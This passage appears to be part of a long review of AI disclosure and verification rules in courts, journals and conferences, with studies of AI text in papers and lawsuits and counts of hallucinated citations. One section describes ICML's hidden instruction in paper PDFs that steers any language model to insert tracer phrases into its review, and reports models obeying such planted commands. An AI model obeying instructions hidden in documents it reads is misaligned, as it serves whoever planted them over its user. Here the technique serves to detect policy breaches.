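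Williams argues that institutions fill this gap with procedure, such as training courses, checklists and policies that tell people to verify. The firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had told its lawyers in writing to check AI output independently, but one still filed papers containing hallucinations. Williams concludes that a policy is useless unless it specifies how much checking the tool and task need. The case supports this only weakly, because the lawyer didn't follow the policy, and looking up every citation would have exposed the fake ones without any knowledge of the tool's error rate.

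The objection is much stronger for mistakes that a reader can't see. Williams separates errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling decision that the tool missed. Nothing in the text points to a missing decision, so a reader can find it only by redoing the research. Gary Sasso raised this problem with the Fifth Circuit, and New York's model rule doesn't address it. Opinion 512 does in principle, but a lawyer can't judge how much of a tool's research to repeat without knowing how often the tool misses something.

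Lawyers have had better evidence of how well technology-assisted review works. This older kind of software sorts a fixed set of documents, so lawyers can test a sample to estimate what share of the relevant ones it found. A brief has no fixed set of correct sentences to sample. Benchmarks can still measure how often a tool misses a controlling case on questions with known answers, but legal experts must first agree on the answers, and somebody must update them as the law changes.

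Until such tests exist, lawyers can respond to the uncertainty in the five ways Williams lists: turning down the task, doing it without the tool, using the tool only for parts they can check, checking everything, or checking what they can and accepting the remaining risk. On a task like finding every relevant case, only the last option saves much time, because checking everything can take as long as the original work. But that option leaves the client at risk from an omission.

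The usual reply is that general duties don't go out of date. The New York City Bar kept Opinion 2024-5 general because the tools change so quickly. Orders from 2023 still name Google Bard, which has since been renamed, while the duty to read a case before citing it needs no amendment when a product's name changes. A rule that specified an error rate would be even worse, because the figure could be wrong within months.

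But this defends only the duties. The guidance that explains them does age. California has replaced its 2023 document, and New York's state bar has recommended periodic updates to its own guidelines. The reply also doesn't help a lawyer who accepts the duty and wants to know how to meet it. Courts and bars can address both sides' concerns by keeping the rule general and publishing test results separately, with the date, task and tool version. Williams proposes that computer scientists build shared benchmarks of this kind, along with software that lets a firm run the same tests on its own documents. A court could then treat a published result as part of what a reasonable lawyer should have known, without naming any product in its rules.

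## AI policies of journals, conferences and courts themselves

Three or four filings in the Federal Court of Canada declared AI use in 2024, but the court doesn't know how many should have. Scientific journals have similar disclosure rules, and researchers can estimate how much AI use goes undisclosed because they have run statistical tests for AI text on millions of papers. Conference organisers have also tried rules that don't rely on disclosure, including an AI ban with a hidden test and a requirement that authors explain their work on video. Judges have had to regulate AI use in their own chambers too, after AI errors led two of them to remove rulings from the record in 2025.

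### What journals require and what authors disclose

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the AI policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their subject rankings. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy on AI use, 27 banned it and 2 allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

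The researchers then estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Language models use some adjectives more often than human writers do. The method counts the adjectives in a group of abstracts and finds the mixture of human and AI text that best explains the counts. It can estimate, for example, that 15% of a group's text came from AI, but it can't identify which abstracts contain that text. From 2023, the AI share rose at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies.

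He and Bu give no error rate for this method, and accept that it may mistake formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers for AI text. They compared it with three others. Two of these, which count words typical of AI and words that have become unexpectedly common since ChatGPT's release, followed almost the same trend (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98). The third, the detector ZeroGPT, which they ran on 30 abstracts a month, agreed less well (0.66). The close correlations suggest that the rise is real, but they don't confirm its level, because the methods could all be too high and still move together.

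He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments sections of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about one in a thousand, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated share of AI text was then roughly 17%, about 40 times as high. He and Bu describe this as one disclosure for every 40 papers with signs of AI use, which is a loose reading because the 17% is an estimated share of text, not of papers. The search could also have missed disclosures made elsewhere, such as in the cover letters or submission forms that a few journals use and readers never see. But even if it missed nine disclosures out of ten, the gap would still be about fourfold.

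In their title, He and Bu fault the policies for not slowing AI use, which is a little unfair. Nearly all the policies allow AI for writing and editing, so there was no reason to expect less AI use in journals that had one. A better test is whether the policies increased disclosure, and they don't seem to have. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of all the journals had such policies. This comparison is rough because He and Bu don't know when each journal adopted its policy, so some papers may have come out before the policy did.

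The American Association for Cancer Research, which publishes ten cancer research journals, could examine submissions as well as published papers. Evanko and Di Natale (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*) ran a commercial detector on 46,500 abstracts, 46,021 methods sections and 29,544 reviewers' comments from 2021 to 2024. The detector came from the New York company Pangram Labs, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025), which relays a *Nature* report.

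Evanko and Di Natale measured false alarms using submissions from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which they could treat as written by people. The detector wrongly flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from that period, or 0.22%, and 0.03% of reviewers' comments. In 2024 it flagged 23% of abstracts, 10% of methods sections and 4.8% of reviewers' comments. At the earlier error rate, about 26 of the 2,749 abstracts flagged in 2024 would be mistakes. This assumes that people still write as they did before ChatGPT, and some may have picked up its style. The study also doesn't measure how much AI text the detector missed.

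The association requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit, and Price reports that fewer than 25% did so. The figure makes sense only as a share of the authors who had used AI, because a quarter of all authors would be nearly everyone who had used it. It is far higher than He and Bu's one in 40. A likely reason is that the association asks every author at submission, whereas many journals only state the request in their guidelines. The two studies also measured different things.

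Some of the authors who stayed silent may have thought they had nothing to disclose. The detector can't distinguish abstracts that AI wrote from ones it translated or edited, and authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to submit AI text. Many of the flagged abstracts could therefore be researchers' own findings put into better English. Other authors may have known they had to disclose AI use but feared the reaction. Editors rejected manuscripts with AI text before peer review much more often than other manuscripts, wherever the authors worked, but they may not have been punishing AI use, since weaker papers may rely on it more.

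### A ban with a hidden test

The American Association for Cancer Research's journals banned generative AI in peer review in late 2023. The number of reviews that an AI detector flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of that year. Evanko and Di Natale report a fall of more than 50%, but these counts give 26%. The number then resumed its steady rise, so reviewers seem to have responded to the announcement more than to the rule.

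The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) enforced its 2026 ban much more strictly. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors could insist that nobody use a language model to review their paper (Policy A) or let reviewers use one to understand the paper and polish their reviews (Policy B). Reviewers also chose between the policies, and authors who insisted on Policy A had to be willing to follow it as reviewers. No reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A, so everyone bound by the ban had agreed to it.

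*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes the organisers' method. They compiled 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each submitted paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. Human readers wouldn't see it, but a reviewer who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably paste the phrases too. The chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion. A person read every flagged review in case the reviewer had noticed the phrases and was reporting them.

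The organisers deleted 795 offending reviews by 506 reviewers, and removed 51 of these reviewers because more than half of their reviews were affected. They also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, without considering their merits. Each of these papers had named one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer" of other people's papers, and that author had broken the ban. Co-authors lost their submission even if they had reviewed nothing. The chairs first wrote that all 506 reviewers were linked to rejected papers, then corrected the figure to 398. The other 108 broke the same ban but had no paper rejected, because they weren't reciprocal reviewers for any active paper.

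A count of declarations depends both on how many people used AI and on how many of them admit it. ICML's count doesn't depend on honesty, but it is a minimum, because it leaves out reviewers who removed the instruction or rewrote the output, and cases where the model didn't follow the instruction. In the organisers' experiments, most models followed it over 80% of the time. The method mainly catches careless reviewers, so a count of zero would not have shown that nobody used AI.

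Agarwal and colleagues describe the 795 as about 1% of all reviews. That total includes reviews under Policy B, so the rate among reviewers who had promised to use no AI must have been higher.

The test is also much less likely than a detector that judges style to flag a reviewer wrongly. The organisers calculated a 0.0001 probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A. At its measured error rate, the cancer association's detector would have wrongly flagged about 25 of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews. That many errors is acceptable when a publisher is estimating a trend, but not when a conference rejects papers because of a flag.

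ICML could use this method because it controlled the document that reviewers were reading. A journal cannot check its authors this way, because they write the document themselves. ICML's ban was also absolute, so the organisers never had to decide whether a model had acted as a co-author or only as an editor. ICLR, another machine learning conference, requires both authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models, and in 2026 it rejected papers that made "extensive" use without disclosing it. Enforcing this rule requires judging each paper's text, and a cautious organiser will act mainly on obvious signs such as invented references.

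The hidden test may not work for long. The method was public for almost the entire review period, so reviewers could have learned of it, and Agarwal and colleagues call it easy to circumvent. It also relies on models following commands they find in documents, which developers are trying to prevent. Most models followed such commands in early 2026, which is a small point in favour of Judge Rosenstengel's note to AI agents.

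Researchers disagree about whether conferences should use hidden prompts to catch AI peer reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, a critic named Atito calls the prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review untouched and puts too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replies that they are workable and that researchers overwhelmingly supported them. Neither rebuts the other. The prompts caught reviewers breaking a promise, but ICML's chairs did not claim that the deleted reviews were worse than the others.

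### Allowing AI and asking for an explanation

Some conferences have lifted their bans on AI-generated text. In 2026, FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, barred authors from generating text with language models but allowed disclosed help with grammar and formatting. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains that authors may now generate content with AI if they disclose substantive uses and take full responsibility for the work. The change matches the wider policy of the conference's sponsor, the Association for Computing Machinery, but the disclosure rule is as hard to check as the ban was to enforce.

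The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has gone further for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the problem as papers that make progress on important questions although their authors don't understand the question, why it was asked, or the field. Such a paper might be correct, but researchers also attend the conference to learn from one another, and its committee sees little use in a talk by someone who can't answer basic questions about the result.

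The committee adopted five measures, which it calls experiments:

- Nobody may be an author on more than five submissions.
- Authors submit under their own names.
- Every submission is public.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors, committee members and reviewers may all use language models, and should disclose how.

Some of these measures solve problems ICML had. Reviewers who upload an unpublished paper to a chatbot may leak it, but a paper that is already public can't be leaked. Authors must also consent before reviewers can use AI on their work.

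STOC's call for papers requires authors to disclose "substantive use" of AI, but exempts minor copy-editing and improvements to the grammar or clarity of their own text. In its explanation, the committee goes further, saying it expects everyone to disclose AI use fully and suggesting a paragraph on it in every paper, even one written without AI. An author who had a chatbot smooth a few sentences would not have to disclose it under the call, but might feel obliged to after reading the explanation. The mismatch matters less than it would in Canada, because STOC doesn't depend on disclosure to identify the papers it is worried about.

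STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a video of 20 to 30 minutes on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. At least one author must present and be visible. AI may help with the slides and the editing, but it may not deliver the talk. The committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

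This requirement doesn't need a definition of AI. An author who used AI for most of the proof and then learned it thoroughly can pass, while an author who can't explain a proof may fail whether a chatbot or a co-author wrote it. The video also gives most of the work to the authors, who know the paper best. If each video had one viewer, the 99 committee members would each have six to eight hours to watch.

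A recording can't show whether authors can answer questions, which is the committee's main worry. Someone could read out a script that a chatbot wrote, and the reviewer couldn't interrupt to ask why a step works. Only one author has to appear, so the others may understand none of the paper. The rule also creates a risk for researchers who are nervous on camera or speak hesitant English. The instructions say that production quality won't count, but they don't define a poor talk.

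It is too early to say whether the measures work. After about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, the committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new limits. STOC's public list has 1,665. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the five-paper limit, and the list may include papers whose authors never sent a video, so the total doesn't prove that the limit failed. The committee will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027.

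### Judges' rules for their own chambers

In June and July 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings containing the kinds of errors that courts had been punishing lawyers for. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew his opinion in a securities case against CorMedix after the defendants' lawyers wrote to him. According to Grassley (2025), a letter from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the lawyers had found quotations that the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and misstated case outcomes. Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without authorisation, and that his chambers had released the opinion by mistake.

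Neals had already banned generative AI in research and drafting, but only verbally, according to FedScoop. He has since put the ban in writing, so staff can no longer claim they didn't know about it. That could matter a good deal with interns. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts*, one commentator warned that students who learned to write with AI may arrive in chambers assuming it is allowed. A written ban still doesn't give the judge a way to notice a breach.

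Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi told the judiciary's Administrative Office that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order, and that his staff had put an early, unreviewed draft on the docket on July 20 (Wingate 2025). The defendants pointed out the errors, and the court replaced the order three days later. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases exposes any that don't exist, as would the *National Law Review*'s proposal that lawyers upload the cases they cite. It wouldn't catch an invented quotation from a party, as in the CorMedix opinion, because that requires checking the record.

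Wingate mentions in a footnote that his chambers' citation-checking tool contains AI and that clerks verify its work. A literal ban on all AI in chambers would also prohibit this tool, which helps catch AI's mistakes.

Wingate was slower to explain the mistakes than courts expect lawyers to be. In his August 1 order he called them "clerical", and he described the clerk's use of Perplexity in a letter of October 21, after Senator Grassley had asked about it. He also removed the faulty order from public view so that nobody would cite it. A notice on the order could have achieved that reasonable aim and left the error visible.

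The judiciary issued interim guidance on July 31, too late for either ruling. Bloomberg Government reports that the courts declined to release the text, so outsiders know it mainly from a letter to Grassley by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). The guidance applies to judges and their staff, and consists of recommendations:

- not delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI
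- taking extreme care with AI on novel legal questions
- independently verifying everything AI produces
- considering whether to disclose AI use, and to whom
- considering which tasks people may use locally approved tools for

The advice on verification is as strict as the duty most courts place on lawyers. The advice on disclosure is weaker than many judges' orders because it leaves the decision to the person who used the tool. The difference is partly justified, since a lawyer's brief goes to an opponent who is paid to attack it, and a judge gives reasons that an appeal court can review. But the parties in both 2025 cases had to find the errors themselves, and knowing that AI had been involved would have helped them.

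The suggestion that courts define tasks as well as approve tools will probably stay useful. Keeping the guidance unpublished is harder to defend, because lawyers can't tell whether a judge has followed it. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* publicly sets out how judges use AI and what safeguards apply. According to InternetUA, Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the US judiciary's 24-member task force on AI, said in September 2026 that it had identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, and that more guidance was likely within a year. Three federal appeals courts were by that September using AI to check whether tens of thousands of filings met their procedural and technical rules.

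### A survey of federal judges

The best evidence on what judges do comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026). One of the researchers is Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who had urged the Fifth Circuit to drop AI from its proposed certificate. The researchers randomly sampled 502 of 1,738 active federal judges, taking the same proportion of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. In December 2025 they emailed the sample a confidential five-minute survey, and 112 judges replied (22.3%). Bankruptcy judges responded at the highest rate (33.7%), followed by district judges (23.6%) and magistrate judges (18.1%). Only six of 51 appeals judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about them.

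For a question that splits judges evenly, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty comes from who chose to answer. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, while those who use it quietly may have preferred not to, and nobody knows which effect was stronger.

About 62% of the judges who replied had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% did so at least weekly. They preferred tools made for lawyers, with 38% having used Westlaw's AI research features and 29% ChatGPT. The most common purpose was legal research (30%), and only 1.8% used AI to draft documents they file in cases. They reported more research use among their staff (40%), but several admitted that they didn't know what their staff did, which is a real weakness in the figure. Neals, for example, had an intern who broke his ban.

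The researchers also asked 108 judges about their AI policy for people who work in chambers. The table pairs each answer with one judge's description of what it meant in practice.

| Policy on AI in chambers | Share of judges | What one such judge allows |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7.4% | Westlaw or Lexis research tools, only to summarise large amounts of material |
| Permitted | 25.9% | Starting research with AI inside Westlaw or Lexis |
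| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% | Research, if someone independently verifies the sources |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% | Legal research on Westlaw, nothing else |
| No official policy | 24.1% | Westlaw or Lexis products for research, but not drafting |

These five judges gave different answers but have nearly the same rule. Other judges were stricter or looser, and some do ban AI outright. Even so, the answers of the 20% who reported formally prohibiting AI can't all be taken literally, and neither can those of the third who reported permitting it. Newman's ban in Ohio also exempts Westlaw. Only 6.7% of bankruptcy judges reported a formal ban, compared with about 26% of magistrate and district judges, but the groups were small enough that two or three answers could shift these figures noticeably.

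Training may explain some of the variety. Only 39% of judges recalled the court administration offering any, and about three-quarters of those had attended.

Jaitley and colleagues deliberately left AI undefined in their survey of judges and listed products by name instead. When asked what they used AI for, 51% of judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", although only 38% had never used any of the listed tools. Fifteen judges said they didn't use AI but also reported using a listed tool, three of them every week. The researchers suggest that these judges may have made a mistake or use AI too rarely to think of it. Some may also not regard a feature inside Westlaw as AI. Lawyers face the same uncertainty when a judge orders them to disclose their AI use. One judge asked whether text prediction counted, and one formal ban on generative AI in chambers was qualified with "depending on how you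 define that term".

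## What is known about compliance in US courts

To measure compliance with an AI rule, a court would need to know how many filers used AI, how many disclosed it, how many checked the output, and whether the rule reduced errors. Researchers have estimated how much AI text appears in the complaints that open US lawsuits, but their studies don't show whether filers disclosed the AI use or checked the text. The best-known count of AI errors includes only errors that a judge wrote about.

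### AI text in federal complaints

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, tested 1,600 federal civil complaints, 200 for each year from 2019 to 2026, with an AI-text detector from Pangram Labs, whose detector the cancer journals also used. To choose each complaint, they picked a random day and then a random civil case filed that day, and kept the opening document if its description matched a complaint or petition and it had at least 500 characters of text. They removed the header that the court system adds and flagged a complaint if the detector gave any probability above zero that AI had generated its contents.

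| Year of filing | Complaints flagged | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% | 0.0–0.7% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.3–3.6% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.7–7.0% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% | 7.0–15.5% |
| 2026 (early months) | 36 of 200 | 18.0% | 13.3–23.9% |

The top row shows how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI writing. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, so people wrote nearly all of those 800 complaints, and the detector wrongly flagged at most one. False alarms therefore can't explain the later rise. The intervals show how far chance could shift each figure. Two hundred complaints a year are enough to establish the rise since 2024, but the increase from two flagged complaints in 2023 to seven in 2024 could be due to chance.

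It is harder to know how much AI text the detector missed. Shah and Levy rely on an earlier benchmark in which Pangram missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI text, but it did not include legal documents. Any missed AI text would make the true shares higher.

The sample also leaves out many people without lawyers. It comes from CourtListener's RECAP archive, which holds documents uploaded by users of a browser extension, mostly lawyers, journalists and legal researchers. Shah and Levy point out that if self-represented litigants use AI more than lawyers do, the true share for all complaints is probably above 18%. Choosing the day first also makes a case filed on a quiet day more likely to be selected than one filed on a busy day, though this probably matters less.

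These findings don't show that 18% of filers had a duty to disclose. Plaintiffs usually file complaints before the court assigns a judge, so they don't yet know whose standing order will apply. The Northern District of Texas's disclosure rule doesn't cover complaints at all. The detector also responds only to wording, so it would miss a lawyer who took case names from a chatbot but wrote the argument unaided. Shah and Levy say, without citing a source, that most district courts now make lawyers certify whether they used AI. The rules covered so far don't support this, since many come from single judges and some courts, such as the Southern District of Texas, only urge filers to check.

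Surveys give much higher figures for AI use of any kind. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a Law360 survey in which 96% of summer associates, the law students who work at firms between terms, said they used AI at work. Detectors would not find most of that use in a complaint.

### Evidence from writing style

Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* uses a larger sample and a simpler test. It starts with about 2.8 million federal civil filings from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT's release, plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of these cases, and the share was almost flat. Afterwards it averaged 16.94% and rose by about three percentage points a year.

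The study then examines the text of 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in two categories where the rise was steep, civil rights and "other statutory" cases. It scores each complaint on three features that earlier research associates with AI prose: sentences of similar length, a high density of words that AI models use unusually often, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint is flagged as AI if its average rank across the three is above the 75th percentile. Some people write this way without AI, so the study subtracts the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that were also flagged. The remaining share is 13.9% among complaints that plaintiffs drafted freely and 4.3% among those on a court's standard form, which leaves less room for AI-written text.

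Cohen-Sasson checks the measure in four ways. The quarterly share of flagged complaints rises in step with ChatGPT's user numbers (a correlation of 0.94), but many things rose in those years, so this proves little. The three features also increasingly appear together in the same complaint, which is stronger evidence. All three were high in 2.08% of complaints before ChatGPT and 8.31% afterwards, a much larger rise than separate changes in each would produce. The features moved in the expected directions, and the increase also appears with stricter and looser cut-offs, which put it between 10.3% and 15.4%.

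In the study, the flagged complaints that plaintiffs drafted freely had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.40 for unflagged complaints from the same period, so a plaintiff who uses a chatbot has more citations to check. Of these flagged complaints, 79.4% came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones. First-time plaintiffs are less likely to know that a judge has a standing order on AI or what it requires.

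Among cases that had ended, courts also dismissed more of the flagged complaints (61.1%) than of the others (53.6%). A chatbot may have helped people file weak claims that they would otherwise have dropped, so this difference doesn't show that AI harmed the cases. Dismissals also don't show whether anyone checked the citations, because judges dismiss many complaints for lack of jurisdiction or failure to state a plausible claim.

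### The Georgetown objections

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes Shah and Levy's work, arguing that the rise in self-representation began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that hardship could explain it. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on a credit card get sued and can't afford a lawyer. The largest jump in self-representation came in 2025, when federal agencies were dropping enforcement cases that might have spared people from having to sue for themselves.

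The surge in cases without lawyers may have causes other than AI, and Shah and Levy say they don't identify a causal effect. A wave of debt collection suits fits their data badly, because the rise came almost entirely from plaintiffs, and the number of cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly. The loss of federal enforcement fits better, since it would push people to sue. But neither explanation accounts for the AI text in the filings. A person can file because of debt and still use a chatbot to write the complaint, and a court deciding whether to regulate AI needs to know about the chatbot use whatever the reason for the lawsuit.

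The response calls Pangram a black box, notes that its benchmark didn't include legal text, and cites research in which detectors wrongly flagged the work of non-native English speakers. These are good reasons to distrust a flag on any one complaint, but weaker reasons to doubt Shah and Levy's totals, because the 800 early complaints were legal text and only one was flagged. The response also cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Such misses would make the published shares too low, which supports the view that AI use is common. The response wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as the work of people without lawyers. The sample included lawyers' complaints and probably had too few from people without lawyers.

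The choice of detector settings is a more serious difficulty. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same 2026 complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on how the researchers set it. They calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found hallucinated material, because AI had almost certainly helped to write them, and added a set of controls. They then estimated what share of new complaints resembled these filings more than filings written before ChatGPT. That share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) adds that the finding also holds for San Francisco and that the analysis excludes debt collection cases.

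State and federal courts attract different litigants, so the figures of a third in California and 18% in federal court can both be right. The Stanford method probably undercounts AI use, because its examples of AI writing come from people careless enough to cite fake cases, and a thoroughly edited chatbot draft may read more like human writing from 2019. So by 2026, AI had probably helped write at least a sixth of federal complaints, and a larger share in some state courts.

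### Charlotin's database of hallucination cases

Most counts of AI errors in court come from the AI Hallucination Cases database, which Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches in Paris, began in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem. By November 23, 2026, it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and his coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to get.

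Charlotin includes a case if a court or tribunal gave AI more than a passing mention and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. He also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgement call. He doesn't try to track every fake citation, so those that nobody noticed are missing, as are those that the other side pointed out but the judge ignored.

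Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, when it held 2,184 cases, and counted the 1,492 American ones:

| US entries | Number |
|---|---|
| Self-represented litigants | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers, by year: 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026 to October | 4, 14, 207, 361 |
| Lawyer entries marked as leading to a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyer entries in which the tool is implied or unidentified | 466 |

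People without lawyers account for 59% of the American entries, but they bring only about 17% of federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The comparison is loose because the database also covers state courts, where more people go without a lawyer, but it suggests that rules aimed at lawyers miss most of the problem. The database lists only 116 professional sanctions, so an entry often means no more than a warning or an order to explain.

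Four out of five lawyer entries don't name the tool that produced the error. Among the rest, ChatGPT is the most common, with about 57 mentions, but 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. This weakens the case for rules that exempt such products. These counts don't show that the products are as risky as ChatGPT, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers prepared with each.

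### The fall in 2026

The database grew very quickly at first. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 decisions on December 29, 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The quarterly count has since dropped. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the drop mainly to better AI models and tools, and describes hallucinations as "mostly a technical issue".

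Some of the fall is probably due to decisions that have not yet been added to the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026 if those figures cover the whole database. It held only 712 when 2025 was nearly over, so Charlotin must have found about 230 older decisions later, adding a third to the earlier total. The latest quarters always look low because there has been less time for their decisions to be added. The third quarter would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's present count. The fourth quarter's pace of roughly 200 cases is so far below the others that late additions may not close the gap, but it is too soon to know.

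The database lists cases by the date of the court's decision, which can come months after the filing. A drop in third-quarter cases may therefore reflect briefs filed in the spring.

Evidence on whether the models have improved is mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations. Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the improvement didn't last, and GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones. This is a problem for Charlotin's explanation, since many self-represented litigants use free tools. But GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and people filing in the summer of 2026 had newer models. The results therefore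 help explain the growth in 2025 but are weaker evidence against an improvement since.

The kinds of error may also be changing. Besides invented cases, Liu and colleagues list wrong page references, altered quotations and real cases that don't support the argument, all of which are harder to spot. If better tools led to briefs with fewer invented cases but more misdescribed ones, judges would write fewer opinions about hallucinations even though the briefs were no more reliable. Charlotin records misquoted and misdescribed cases, but only when a court notices them.

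### Why the fall is not evidence for the orders

Changes in the number of cases do not show whether AI orders work, because AI use, the models and the attention of judges were all changing over the same period. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 while the orders were multiplying, and cases fell in 2026 after hundreds of judges had issued them.

Courts also tend to act after something has gone wrong, as Starr did after *Mata* and the Tenth Circuit did after a run of AI-related filings. Courts with rules are therefore likely to have had more problems beforehand. For example, a court that usually sees three fake-case briefs a quarter might see six in one quarter and respond with an order. If the next quarter brings the usual three, the order will seem to have halved the errors even though it changed nothing.

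The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A judge who has just issued an order may tell clerks to look up every citation, and the clerks will find fake cases they would have missed before. The recorded number of fake cases then rises even if fewer people file them.

Comparisons between regions can mislead, because Cohen-Sasson's figures show that regions already differed before the Tenth Circuit adopted its certificate. In data ending in 2025, the study flagged 33.3% of freely drafted complaints in the states of the Tenth Circuit, the highest share, and 14.9% in those of the Ninth, the lowest. A researcher who compared the two regions in 2027 might find more AI errors in the one with the rule, but most of that difference could have existed before the rule.

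### A comparison that could test the orders

Neither Shah and Levy nor Cohen-Sasson compares judges who have orders with judges who don't. Federal courts make this comparison possible because most districts assign cases to judges largely at random, so litigants before a judge with an order should resemble those before a judge without one in the same courthouse. Chicago in early 2024 was a promising setting, since two magistrate judges there, Fuentes and Cole, had different disclosure rules.

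A researcher would draw a random sample of briefs filed before both groups of judges, from before and after the orders. Briefs suit the purpose better than complaints because parties know who their judge is when they file them. The researcher would look up every cited case and record the share of briefs that cite at least one that doesn't exist. Comparing how that share changed in each group would control for lasting differences between the groups, such as one judge's reputation for strictness. Looking up every citation, rather than counting the errors that judges mention, would keep the results from depending on how closely judges check citations.

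Liu and colleagues tested an AI agent that could search legal databases. It caught every nonexistent citation and 97.1% of those with the wrong case name, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often lack the official page numbers. A study of invented cases is therefore practical now, but a study of subtler errors would need people to read the opinions.

The harder problem is the number of briefs. An illustrative calculation assumes that AI wrote 18% of briefs, the share that Shah and Levy found for complaints, and that filers left one in ten of those unchecked. It also assumes that each brief cites ten cases and that the tool invents 6.57% of them, as GPT-5.1 did. The chance that an unchecked brief contains at least one fake case is then 1 − 0.9343¹⁰, or about 49%. Multiplying 18% by 10% by 49% gives 0.9%, so roughly one brief in a hundred would cite a fake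 case.

The standard formula for comparing two shares, *p*₁ without an order and *p*₂ with one, requires this many briefs in each group:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that isn't there.

| Briefs with a fake case, no order | Briefs with a fake case, with order | Briefs needed in each group |
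|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 1% | 0.8% | about 35,000 |
| 5% | 2.5% | about 900 |

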